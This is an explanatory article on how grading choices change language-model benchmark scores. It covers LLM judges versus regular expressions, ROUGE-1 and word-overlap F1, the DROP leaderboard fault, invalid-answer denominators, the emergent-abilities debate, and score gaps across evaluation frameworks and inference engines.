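| GSM8K, Qwen-3-32B | 59.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| GSM8K, Gemma-3-27B | 82.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.3-70B | 56.0 | 66.3 | 66.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen-3-32B | 59.0 | 73.7 | 73.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma-3-27B | 59.0 | 61.0 | 59.0 |

The judges' scores were within 2 points of the human scores on every benchmark. The regular expression lowered Llama-3.3-70B's GSM8K score by 35 points, which the report attributes to variations in format such as bold, italic or boxed answers. But a regular expression can be more accurate than the judges when a model follows the format the prompt asks for. Gemma-3-27B did, and the regular expression agreed perfectly with the human readings of its answers on all three multiple-choice benchmarks, while the judges scored it 2 points too high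 on MMLU-Pro.

Judges also vary a great deal in quality. *BERT-as-a-Judge* measured how often each grading method agreed with the Nemotron-Super labels, averaged over the 36 models:

| Grading method | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expression and metric | 88.1 | 94.4 | 73.3 | 77.0 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B as judge | 50.2 | 71.2 | 58.7 | 69.3 |
| JudgeLM-33B | 66.6 | 44.3 | 45.5 | 49.3 |
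| Qwen-3 14B as judge | 98.6 | 99.0 | 93.6 | 89.5 |
| Trained classifier | 98.5 | 98.8 | 93.7 | 88.2 |

A small judge model can be much worse than a regular expression. JudgeLM-33B did badly even though its developers trained it for grading. Part of the reason may be that it gives marks from 1 to 10 and the paper counted any mark above 5 as correct.

The trained classifier, which the paper proposes, has 210 million parameters, grades an answer in about a fifth of a second on a laptop, and matches a judge almost 70 times its size. But it learned from about a million verdicts by Nemotron-Super, which also supplied the test labels, so the comparison favours the classifier. Human annotators agreed with 97.5% of the labels they checked, so differences of a point or so between the best methods are smaller than the error in the labels.

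### Checking the reader against people

In one of their checks on their judge, GPT-5.4, Berriche and colleagues compared its verdicts on 80 randomly chosen replies with human judgments, and all 80 matched. This check can't rule out a small error rate, because a judge that was wrong on nearly 4% of replies would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 80.

They therefore also looked for difficult cases. The judge and a rule-based extractor disagreed on 50,456 multiple-choice replies, about one in eight. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the judge on 98.1% of these, so the extractor was probably wrong on most of them. Two people then labelled 120 hard replies, half from this group and half from replies in which the judge had found no answer. The judge was right on 113 (94.2%). Its mistakes included crediting answers that the model hadn't committed to and missing answers amid stray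 output.

The choice of replies to check affects which mistakes the check can find. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that its extraction program agreed with a human reader on 98.7% of 1,280 replies, with 17 misreadings. Agreement was lowest on TruthfulQA, at 96.0%. For AA-Omniscience, a free-response benchmark that a language model grades, the reader checked a random sample of 100 graded answers. On the other benchmarks, the reader checked only replies that the program had scored as wrong or unreadable, so the check could find wrong rejections there but not wrong acceptances. An evaluator also needs to sample replies marked right, especially on multiple-choice questions, where a misread letter is often right by luck.

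Evaluators also disagree about whether a badly formatted answer deserves credit. Someone whose software reads the model's output automatically has good reason to count "B, because..." as a failure if the prompt asked for only a letter. On the other side, Berriche and colleagues found that none of their eight benchmarks sets out to test formatting, and *EuroLLM-22B* argues that formatting should be tested by benchmarks such as IFEval, which measure whether a model follows instructions.

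An evaluator who has saved the outputs can score them under both a strict and a lenient rule with very little extra work. For Primus-Merged on RedSage-Bench, the lenient score of 80.0% is the better measure of its knowledge of security. A developer can see from the strict score of 0.3% that the model almost never replies with the letter alone.

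## Accuracy, word overlap and ROUGE-1

When an answer is longer than a letter or a number, a correct reply can receive full marks, a few marks or none, depending on the metric.

### Counting shared words

Exact match scores an answer 1 or 0. It suits answers that are letters or numbers but not sentences, because two people rarely word a sentence the same way. Word-overlap metrics give partial credit based on how many words the answer shares with the reference.

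Suppose the answer has a words, the reference has r words, and they share m. (A word that appears twice in one text and once in the other counts once.) Then:

- Precision is m / a, the share of the answer's words that also appear in the reference.
- Recall is m / r, the share of the reference's words that also appear in the answer.
- F1 is 2m / (a + r), the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high.

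ROUGE-1 applies these formulas to single words. It belongs to a family of metrics introduced in 2004 for grading summaries. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts. The word-overlap F1 in question-answering benchmarks such as DROP uses almost the same formula, but the program first removes punctuation and articles such as "the".

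| Reference | Answer | Exact match | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | The capital of France is Paris | 0 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| The capital of France is Paris | Paris | 0 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| The capital of France is Paris | The capital of France is Lyon | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The first two answers are right and the third is wrong, but the third has by far the highest F1 because five of its six words match. Exact match is 0 for all three, so it doesn't separate the right answers from the wrong one either. Recall is 1 for the first answer, but it would also be 1 for a reply that listed every capital in Europe.

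ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, can score a false summary above a correct one. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) compares two summaries of the Apollo 11 mission with a reference. One copies much of the reference's phrasing but puts the landing on Mars. The other has the facts right but uses different words, such as "moon rocks" for "lunar samples". The false summary gets a ROUGE-1 F1 of about 0.68 and the correct one about 0.42. Rudd and colleagues recommend scoring each response against several well-written references, which makes a correct paraphrase more likely to match one of them.

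### Why most models scored under 10 on DROP

DROP's answers are short, so word overlap should work reasonably well. But when Hugging Face added the benchmark to its leaderboard in 2023, most models had an F1 below 10 out of 100. Hugging Face investigated, and its blog post *Open LLM Leaderboard* compares the DROP scores with each model's average on the four benchmarks that the leaderboard already used. Models with higher averages should also have scored higher on DROP, but only a few did.

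The first fault was in text normalisation. In the post's example, the correct answer is 10. The model wrote "10", then two line breaks, and then the beginning of an invented new passage about a 2011 census that recorded a population of 1,001,360. The program processed this output in five steps:

1. It split the text at spaces, hyphens and vertical bars. A line break is none of these, so "10", the line breaks and "Passage:" stayed together as one piece.
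2. It removed punctuation, including the colon after "Passage".
3. It rewrote every piece that it could read as a number. The reference 10 became 10.0, but the piece with "10" and "Passage" in it wasn't a number, so it stayed as it was.
4. It removed articles and tidied the white space. Only now did "10" become a separate word, too late for the program to turn it into 10.0.
5. It compared the two sets of words. The output had 10, 2011.0 and 1001360.0 among its words, and the reference had only 10.0, so they shared nothing and the F1 was 0.

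Even if the number had matched 10.0, the F1 would have been only 2 / (8 + 1), or 0.22, because after normalisation the output has eight words and the reference has one.

The team behind Zeno, a tool for exploring model outputs, then looked at five models in more detail. They found that no model got any decimal answers right, and that good models that wrote long answers had lower F1 scores. Hugging Face traced both problems to the use of a full stop as the stop sequence. If a model was about to write 12.25, generation ended after 12.

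The same setting also let some models write too much. In the prompt's solved examples, a new passage follows each answer. A model that copied this pattern well gave its answer, started a new passage, and stopped only at the first full stop in that passage. The extra words did not affect recall, but they lowered precision and therefore F1.

Hugging Face tested a simple fix by cutting the stored outputs at the first line break and re-scoring them. In the example above, this leaves only "10", so the number matches. The new scores agreed well with the models' results on other benchmarks.

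Re-scoring couldn't restore the missing decimals, however. In 10% of cases the reference was a decimal and the output matched its beginning. Of the other outputs, 40% ended in a number that the full stop might have cut short. Hugging Face estimated that it would need to re-run more than half of the examples to get correct results, and the update had already taken eight years of GPU time. The LM Evaluation Harness had followed DROP's official code closely, so the benchmark itself needed a new scoring program. Hugging Face took DROP off the leaderboard about three weeks after adding it.

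### ROUGE-1 as a measure of truth

On TruthfulQA, evaluators use ROUGE-1 to decide whether a sentence is true. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions, each with several true and several false reference answers. Their main results come from people who judged each reply, but this is expensive, so they also tested automatic metrics. (The benchmark also has a multiple-choice version, which evaluators score by likelihood and which frameworks implement in different ways.)

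The ROUGE-1 version compares the answer with every reference and calculates

score = (best match with a true reference) − (best match with a false reference)

If the score is above zero, the answer counts as true. This rule can misclassify a true answer that denies a myth by repeating most of its wording. Suppose the question is what happens if you smash a mirror, the closest true reference is "The mirror will shatter", and the closest false one is "You will have seven years of bad luck". The answer "You will not have seven years of bad luck" has an F1 of 0.15 with the true reference and 0.94 with the false one. Its score is −0.79, so it counts as false.

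Lin and colleagues measured how often each metric agreed with the human verdicts. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Source of the answers | Mark everything false | ROUGE-1 | GPT-judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | 79.6 | 89.0 | 96.2 |
| GPT-3 175B, prompt encouraging truthful answers | 41.9 | 91.9 | 95.1 |
| GPT-3 175B, prompt encouraging false answers | 87.5 | 84.8 | 93.6 |
| GPT-2 117M | 64.6 | 63.8 | 89.1 |
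| UnifiedQA 60M | 42.0 | 54.8 | 86.8 |
| A human participant | 6.0 | 71.7 | 89.5 |

The column for marking everything false is a baseline that scores well on models that mostly give false answers, so ROUGE-1's 89.0% agreement with human judgments on GPT-3 175B is less impressive than it sounds. ROUGE-1 beat this baseline on 17 of the paper's 19 models and prompts, sometimes by only a few points. On UnifiedQA 60M, ROUGE-1 did worse than marking every answer true, which would have matched human judgments 58.0% of the time.

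Lin and colleagues trained GPT-judge, a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, on human judgments, and it agreed with people more often than ROUGE-1 did in every row. It was trained on other model families' answers to the same 817 questions, so its accuracy applies only to this benchmark. It also made more mistakes on long answers.

The definition of a good answer matters here as much as the method of detecting one. Under the benchmark's definition, a model that replies "No comment" to every question is perfectly truthful. GPT-3 175B gave true answers to 58.1% of questions with the prompt that encourages truthfulness and 20.4% with the default prompt. When answers also had to be informative, the figures were 21.4% and 18.2%, so most of the 38-point gain came from uninformative answers.

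### Different programs, different ROUGE scores

Two papers that report ROUGE-1 may not have measured the same thing. An evaluator can apply stemming, which cuts words down to a common root so that "landing" matches "lands". An evaluator can also remove common words such as "of", shorten the texts before scoring, or report recall instead of F1.

Grusky (2023), in *Rogue Scores*, measured these effects on a single, very simple summariser that copies the first three sentences of a news article. The outputs stayed the same throughout, and only the scoring changed:

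| Change in scoring | Change in ROUGE-1 (points) |
|---|---|
| Report recall instead of F1 | +10.88 |
| Apply stemming | +1.68 |
| Report F1.2 instead of F1 | +1.33 |
| Remove common words | −2.21 |
| Cut summaries to 75 bytes (recall) | −27.92 |

The five best models on this dataset differed by 0.50 points on average, and stemming alone moves a score by more than three times that gap. Grusky suspects that about half of published scores use stemming.

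F1.2 is a version of F1 that gives recall more weight. Its formula is (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R), where P is precision, R is recall and β = 1.2. It raises the first Paris answer's score from 0.29 to 0.33. Grusky found F1.2 in a Microsoft package that hundreds of papers have used to score image captions and other text. The package's history suggests that a programmer confused two options of the original ROUGE program.

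Grusky also reviewed 2,834 papers that report ROUGE scores. Only 5% list the parameters, and 35% cite the software. Of those software citations, 76% point to packages with scoring errors. By Grusky's criteria, 20% of the papers give enough information for someone else to repeat the scoring. Grusky contrasts this with the 39% of psychology studies that were successfully replicated in a well-known project. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the psychologists repeated the experiments, while Grusky checked whether papers reported the details needed to repeat the scoring.

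The 76% covers any disagreement with the original program on about 13,000 test summaries, for any type of ROUGE. Some packages get nearly every score wrong, but Google's package matches the original on ROUGE-1 without stemming. With stemming, it differs on 14% of summaries. Its ROUGE-L scores are wrong far more often. So the 76% overstates the risk of error in a ROUGE-1 score if the reader knows which package and options produced it.

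To show how much scoring choices alone can raise a result, Grusky used a faulty package and favourable settings to score the summariser that copies three sentences. Its ROUGE-1 rose from 40.34 to 73.89, while the best real model in the comparison had 47.78.

### The choice of references

A word-overlap score also depends on who wrote the reference. *Evaluation Should Not Ignore Variation* (Casola, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used three datasets in which several people had summarised the same document, and scored each human summary against the others. On news articles with eleven human summaries each, the highest- and lowest-scoring human summaries of an article differed by about 35 ROUGE-1 points on average. The corresponding gap between summaries from different models was below 20 points. The two figures come from slightly different sets of references, so they are only roughly comparable,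 but they show that ROUGE-1 heavily penalises ordinary differences in wording.

Casola and colleagues then drew references at random, ranked the models, and repeated this 100 times. With one reference per document, as in most datasets, ROUGE rankings from different draws usually agreed only weakly or moderately. On a dataset of very short summaries, however, the rankings were stable under every metric.

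When there are several references, the evaluator can keep an answer's best score or average its scores. An answer with F1 scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 against three references gets 0.6 under the best-match rule and 0.4 under averaging. Averaging gave more stable rankings. Under the best-match rule, ROUGE needed five to ten references to be as stable as BERTScore was with one. BERTScore compares texts using a language model's representations of the words.

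Even with more references, ROUGE may not track the quality of summaries. Three students rated summaries of 48 documents, and ROUGE had little or no correlation with their ratings of individual summaries by recent models. The students often rated the models' summaries above the human ones, which is a problem for any metric that rewards similarity to a human text.

### Which answers the average includes

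Leaving out invalid responses can raise a score far more than in the earlier example, where it rose from 72% to 80%. In one CTI-Bench task, models read 1,000 descriptions of software vulnerabilities and name the type of weakness by its catalogue code. In the audit by Berriche and colleagues, Gemma-4 often produced only repeated digits on this task, and the extraction rule found a code in just two of its outputs, both correct. The released program leaves invalid responses out of the denominator, so the score is 2 out of 2, or 100.0%. Dividing by all 1,000 questions gives 0.2%.

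If c is the number of correct answers, v the number of valid ones and n the number of questions, the two scores are related by

c/n = (c/v) × (v/n)

A reader who has the share of valid answers, v/n, can therefore convert one score into the other. Here are some more cases from the audit, in per cent, with that share worked out from the two scores:

| Model and task | Correct, of valid | Correct, of all | Valid |
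|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4, CTI-Bench weakness codes | 100.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Primus-Nemotron, SECURE weakness questions | 100.0 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Foundation-Sec, SECURE true-or-false questions | 77.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.3, CTI-Bench multiple choice | 66.1 | 24.7 | 37.4 |
| GPT-OSS, CTI-Bench multiple choice | 70.2 | 60.4 | 86.0 |

Foundation-Sec's 77.8% on the true-or-false task comes from seven correct answers out of nine valid ones, although the task has 466 questions. GPT-OSS gave valid answers to most questions, but its score still drops by 10 points when invalid answers count as wrong.

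Dividing by all questions is usually the better choice, because a user who gets no usable answer isn't helped by the model's accuracy on other questions. But 0.2% is a poor estimate of what Gemma-4 knows. Berriche and colleagues measured 70.9% on the same task with standardised prompts, inference settings and grading. An evaluator can also have good reason to leave out a question when the evaluation itself is at fault. Their harness counts unreadable answers as wrong but drops a question if the grading service fails.

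Mixing denominators can also distort the comparison between two tasks. Gemma-4's original scores were 100.0% on the CTI-Bench task and 9.5% on SecEval. When both denominators include all questions, the scores are 0.2% and 9.5%, so SecEval is the better result. Under the standardised harness, they are 70.9% and 78.3%.

### Partial credit, aliases and scales that run backwards

SecEval has 927 questions with more than one correct option, and a model earns a point only if it gives the complete set of letters. If the answer is A and D, a model that replies "D" gets nothing. Berriche and colleagues found that the eight models with readable output gave a single letter on 10.1% to 33.0% of these questions. The prompt may be partly responsible, because its instructions refer to the correct "answers" while some questions are worded as if there were only one.

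An evaluator could compute F1 on letters instead of words. If the correct answer is D and one other letter, the reply "D" has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. A model that replies "ABCD" also gets 0.67, with precision and recall swapped. Partial credit rewards incomplete knowledge, but it can also reward a model for listing every option. Part of AthenaBench uses this kind of F1, so those scores aren't comparable with SecEval's, even though both are reported as percentages.

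Two of the audited benchmarks ask which group carried out a cyberattack. The same group may have several names, such as APT28 and Fancy Bear, so a metric that rejects aliases marks some correct answers wrong.

CTI-Bench's lenient score also accepts groups related to the right one. In one case the reference was SideCopy and Llama-3.3 answered Transparent Tribe, a related group, which is wrong under the strict score and right under the lenient one. On the task's 50 questions, Llama-3.3 scored 44.0% under strict scoring and 70.0% under lenient scoring, while Qwen3.6 scored 32.0% and 62.0%. Accepting an alias corrects a scoring error, but accepting a related group changes what the task measures, since someone acting on the answer would investigate the wrong attackers.

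Llama-3.3 scored 0.0% on AthenaBench's version of the task, which uses a strict scoring rule and different questions. Because the questions differ, the scoring rule can't account for all of the 70-point gap between the two benchmarks.

Some metrics also run backwards. When models estimate the severity of a vulnerability, CTI-Bench reports the mean absolute deviation (MAD), which is the average distance between the model's severity score and the correct one. Lower is better. AthenaBench converts the same quantity into a percentage:

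100 × max(0, 1 − MAD / 7.7)

GPT-5.4's MAD on CTI-Bench was 0.98 and Llama-3.3's was 1.59, which this formula would convert to 87.3% and 79.4%. A lower MAD is better, so a reader who assumes that higher scores are better would rank the models correctly by percentage but in the wrong order by MAD. Readers could also mistake the percentage for an accuracy, but 87.3% doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 answered that share of the questions correctly.

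Berriche and colleagues report that models' ranks differed by up to five places between the two benchmarks and attribute this to the opposite scales, which are probably only part of the explanation. Converting a MAD into a percentage only reverses the models' order, so any differences that remain after allowing for direction must have other causes. The benchmarks use different questions and extraction rules, and AthenaBench's program drops unreadable answers. When Berriche and colleagues kept those answers and gave them the largest possible error, the scores of the nine affected models fell by a median of 55.9 points.

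### All-or-nothing metrics and sudden progress

The choice of metric also affects how progress between models looks. In the early 2020s, researchers reported "emergent abilities" on tasks where small models scored near zero and larger ones suddenly did well. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the metric creates most of these jumps.

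Their argument starts from a model that gets each token right with probability p. If an answer has L tokens and exact match requires all of them, the chance of a point is about p^L. The average number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For a five-token answer:

| Chance of each token being right | Exact match (%) | Average wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
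| 0.70 | 16.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.80 | 32.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.90 | 59.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.98 | 90.4 | 0.1 |

Improving p from 0.50 to 0.70 and from 0.70 to 0.90 removes one wrong token each time, but the first improvement adds 14 points to exact match and the second adds 42. A small test set makes the early progress even harder to see. With 20 questions, a model whose true score is 3.1% will probably get none right. (The formula assumes that mistakes on different tokens are independent, which isn't strictly true, but the measured scores followed its general shape.)

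Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Exact match scores jumped for the longer answers, but a score based on the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on exact match. For models whose outputs weren't public, they used published results on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice metric that gives 1 or 0. That percentage is weaker evidence than the arithmetic experiments because it doesn't account for how often researchers used those two metrics overall.

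The same explanation fits a later result in *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025), which tests 19 models on a reasoning benchmark. Models trained with less than about 2 × 10²⁵ operations score near zero, and scores rise sharply above that level. One group of questions ends with a simple division, which small models can do. The paper suggests that errors build up over the earlier steps, so that almost no final answer is right.

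One objection is that a smoother metric may be the wrong one to care about, since someone who needs a sum gets little from four correct digits out of five. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei defends the idea of emergent abilities partly by arguing that they are hard to predict by extrapolating from smaller models. Using a smoother metric addresses this point only if it helps predict when the score that matters will rise.

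Other replies found jumps that remain under smooth metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at different points in training on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar Chinese benchmark. It measured the probability of the correct option, accuracy, and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities). All three began to improve only after the training loss, the model's average error in predicting text, had fallen below a certain level. Part of this delay may come from learning the multiple-choice format. Gu and colleagues saw letter scores stay at chance early in OLMo's training while cloze scores were already improving, and applying a smoother metric to the letters wouldn't remove that delay.

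*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) avoids the multiple-choice format by testing models on addition. It replaces exact match with the model's largest loss on any single token of the answer, which changes smoothly but is high if even one token is badly wrong. The models' results still fell into two clusters instead of spreading evenly between failure and success, so the all-or-nothing metric alone hadn't created the gap. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all.

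## How frameworks bundle these choices

An evaluator could set every field of a configuration by hand, but it is much quicker to install a framework and give it the names of a model and a benchmark. The framework's developers have already written the prompt, chosen likelihood or generation scoring, and set the extraction rule and the metric. Developers of different frameworks make different choices, so two scores on the same benchmark may come from different tests.

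One framework can also contain several tests made from the same questions. The README file for MMLU in the LM Evaluation Harness, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, describes three versions. The main one compares the likelihoods of the answer letters, another uses the cloze format, and the third has the model write the letter.

The *Migration Guide* for version 0.5 of LM Evaluation Harness describes how to switch between such formats from the command line by adding `@mcqa`, `@cloze`, `@generate` or `@cot` (step-by-step reasoning) to the task name. The choice of format can change the score substantially. Gu and colleagues found that Llama3-8B scored 22 points higher on ARC-Challenge with letters than with the cloze format.

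### Three programs for MMLU

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models had much lower MMLU scores there than in Meta's paper. The leaderboard used the LM Evaluation Harness, while Meta's team had adapted the original code from the benchmark's creators at UC Berkeley. Hugging Face found a third version in HELM, a framework from Stanford University, and ran eight models through all three.

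The original code, HELM and the harness used the same questions and put five solved examples in every prompt, but the wording around the questions differed slightly. The original code began by naming the subject, such as US foreign policy. HELM did the same and put "Question:" before each question. The harness left out the subject and added both "Question:" and "Choices:".

The programs differed much more in what they counted as the model's answer:

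- The original code compares the probabilities of the four letters and takes the highest.
- HELM takes the most probable token in the whole vocabulary and gives a point only if that token is the right letter.
- The harness, as it stood in January 2023, added up the log-probabilities of each letter and the answer text after it, and took the option with the highest total.

Suppose a model gives the letter A a log-probability of −0.5 and C one of −1.2, and no other token is as likely as A. The original code and HELM both record A. The harness also adds the log-probability of each option's text. If that is −1.4 for A and −0.3 for C, the totals are −1.9 and −1.5, and the harness records C.

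These are the scores, as shares of questions answered correctly, so a difference of 0.01 is one point:

| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.470 | 0.471 | 0.377 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.351 | 0.339 | 0.342 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 0.269 | 0.275 | 0.340 |
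| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.254 | 0.278 | 0.350 |

LLaMA-65B scored 14.8 points lower in the harness than under the original code, while Falcon-40B scored only 3.1 points lower. Falcon-40B therefore beat LLaMA-65B by 3.9 points in the harness but trailed it by 7.8 under the original code. Hugging Face describes the gap between 0.488 and 0.637 as a 30% difference, which is relative to the lower score and equals 14.9 points.

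The gap between the best and worst scores is also smaller in the harness, at 19.4 points compared with 38.2 under the original code, because the weakest three models gained 7 to 10 points while most of the stronger ones lost about as much or more. Biderman and colleagues later found a similar effect when they scored letters and texts together, which raised GPT-NeoX-20B's score and lowered Mistral-7B's. Hugging Face didn't change the prompt and the scoring rule separately, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't show why Falcon-40B lost so little.

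The original code and HELM gave scores within 2.4 points of each other for every model. A reader in Hugging Face's discussion thread still called HELM's rule broken, arguing that most language models answer in a conversational tone and seldom start with a letter. This is a good objection for instruction-tuned models, but it has little force for these eight, which are base models whose prompts included five solved examples ending in a letter.

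According to Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), a later Stanford evaluation of the major models also required each model to write the letter of its answer after seeing five solved examples. The team used the same prompts for every model except Claude.

Hugging Face considered choosing the program that gave the highest average score, to bring out as much of each model's ability as possible. It said this was the original code, but HELM's average is slightly higher in Hugging Face's own table (0.426 against 0.423). Hugging Face also thought that comparing only the four letters may help weak models too much, because it restricts them to valid answers.

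### The same name after an update

Contributors to the LM Evaluation Harness rewrote its MMLU test to follow the original code while Hugging Face was still working on its post. Hugging Face then started re-running the whole leaderboard. In the README's change log, the rewrite is version 1, and version 2 adds a missing newline to the prompt's description. LLaMA-65B's score of 0.488 comes from the code before version 1, so anyone who runs MMLU in the harness now will get a different test.

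Hugging Face therefore published the commit hashes of the harness and HELM code it had used. A commit hash identifies one exact version of a program's source code, so another evaluator can download the January 2023 version of the harness and check the number.

Updates can also change many benchmarks at once. The release notes for version 0.4.6 of *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues) list a backwards-incompatible change to the characters between prompt and answer when the evaluator uses a chat template, which mainly affects multiple-choice tasks. An answer letter with a space before it is often a different token from the letter alone, so the change can alter which probability the harness reads. The notes include no measurements of the effect on scores.

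Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, has a companion benchmark collection called Inspect Evals, which gives each task a version such as 3-A. According to *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time*, a guide to the collection, the number rises when a change makes new results incomparable with old ones. The letter tracks changes to the interface, such as renaming the option `max_toks` to `max_tokens`, an example from *Task Versioning*. The guide warns that evaluators who ignore the versions may credit a model with an improvement that came from a change in the test.

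A version number doesn't show how much a change affected scores. In the harness's log, the switch to the original MMLU code and the missing newline each count as one version, although the switch changed LLaMA-65B's score by 14.8 points and the newline probably matters much less.

### One model in three frameworks

The 2023 case involved old code and base models, but frameworks still disagree. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the LM Evaluation Harness, HELM and Inspect. They kept the stated settings the same throughout, with 16-bit weights, greedy decoding, no solved examples, 300 questions and the same random seed. They used TruthfulQA and BBQ, a benchmark that tests for social bias in answers to short questions. (They also tried ToxiGen, on implicit hate speech, but only the harness included it.)

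| Framework | What it compares on TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM Evaluation Harness 0.4.5 | Likelihoods of the full answer texts | 0.460 | not included |
| HELM 0.5.5 | Options joined in one prompt, then ranked | 0.617 | 0.910 |
| Inspect 0.3.21 | Likelihoods of the letters A to D | 0.677 | 0.683 |

The scores span 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ. Inspect gave the higher score on TruthfulQA and HELM the higher one on BBQ, so neither framework consistently gives higher scores.

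Li and colleagues explain that the frameworks score different objects under the same benchmark name. The prompts and chat formatting differ too, and nobody can separate these causes without editing the task definitions inside each framework. The choice of object could plausibly be enough on its own. In their own test program, where they controlled everything else, switching between written answers and likelihoods moved the same model's TruthfulQA score by up to 46.8 points. (For that experiment they compressed the model's weights to four bits per number.)

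Each framework drew its own 300 questions, so the questions may have differed. If the draws were random, this can't explain much of the 21.7-point gap. A score on 300 questions has a standard error of about 3 points here, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 4, so the gap is more than five times the expected noise. A framework that drew from a different part of BBQ could produce a larger gap than random draws would.

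Li and colleagues write that HELM's joint multiple-choice method ranks options by likelihood, but Stanford CRFM says that in this method the model generates the letter. Li and colleagues may have used a version that works differently, or one of the descriptions may be wrong. If the model did generate the letter, HELM's score differs from the others in scoring mode as well as in prompt.

Li and colleagues conclude that disclosing a configuration isn't enough to reproduce a score in another framework. That is true of the configuration they held fixed, but it left out the scoring rule and the prompt, and it included greedy decoding, which has no effect when a program only compares likelihoods. The 22-point spans mostly show that frameworks can match on precision, number of examples and seed, which are easy to report, while differing in the settings that matter most.

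Re-implementing a framework's tests produces similar gaps. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapted fourteen benchmarks from HELM and compared its scores with HELM's for three models that both had tested. On four benchmarks, the typical gap was about 25 points, and the outputs showed that models were failing to follow the answer format. The paper excluded those four. On the free-text benchmarks it kept, the typical gap was still about 11 points. It kept benchmarks based on whether the three models ranked in the same order as in HELM. That is a coarse test with so few models, so the score gaps are more useful evidence.

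### Four libraries on GPQA Diamond

Differences between frameworks can be much smaller when all of them let the model write an answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks on new models, compared how four public libraries set up GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice questions in science:

| Library | Instruction in the prompt | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
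| LM Evaluation Harness | Asks for the correct answer and adds a cue to think step by step | none | 0.0 for models run through an API |
| simple-evals (OpenAI) | Asks for step-by-step thinking and a last line with "Answer:" and the letter | depends on the model | 0.5 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Asks for the final answer as a letter | none | 1.0 |
| openbench (Groq) | Asks for a last line with "Answer:" and the letter | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

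No two rows are the same, even though two of the libraries come from OpenAI. The harness also has GPQA templates that are not in the table.

Epoch AI then ran OpenAI's gpt-oss model with different prompts and temperatures, at high reasoning effort. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a gap of about twelve of the 198 questions. Epoch AI found that the differences weren't statistically significant, and that scores varied by about as much when it repeated the same set-up. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports the range without mentioning this, so readers could easily mistake it for a measured effect of the prompt.

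The benchmark is too small for the experiment to rule out a real effect of a few points, but the experiment is good evidence against a 20-point effect for this model. All four libraries have the model write an answer and then search that answer for a letter, whereas the frameworks in the 2023 comparison and in Li and colleagues' tests differed in what they scored. A reasoning model also works through the question whether or not the prompt asks it to, so a cue to think step by step matters less.

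Other benchmarks and models can be more sensitive to the prompt. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* (2026) found that prompt design shifted accuracy by 5 to 9 points across four benchmarks, including MMLU and the materials-science test MatSciBench. The same kind of prompt change raised scores on some types of task and lowered them on others, so no single prompt style would have been fair.

### The program that runs the model

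A framework usually passes the prompt to an inference engine, a program that loads the model's weights, computes the probabilities and produces the tokens. The evaluator often chooses the engine for speed, and two people running the same version of a framework on the same task may use different engines.

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, measured the effect on open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They compared five engines with Hugging Face's transformers library and kept the weights, 16-bit precision, graphics card, greedy decoding and output cap the same. They applied the chat template themselves, so that no engine could format the prompt differently, and ran one prompt at a time. Each score is an average over twelve runs. These are the results in per cent for a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and for Qwen3-4B:

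| Engine | DeepSeek distill, GSM8K | DeepSeek distill, GPQA Diamond | Qwen3-4B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| transformers | 78.47 | 33.33 | 90.83 |
| llama.cpp | 78.24 | 31.82 | 90.45 |
| LMDeploy | 73.54 | 35.86 | 90.45 |
| Ollama | 61.87 | 27.27 | 90.75 |
| SGLang | 78.24 | 31.31 | 90.45 |
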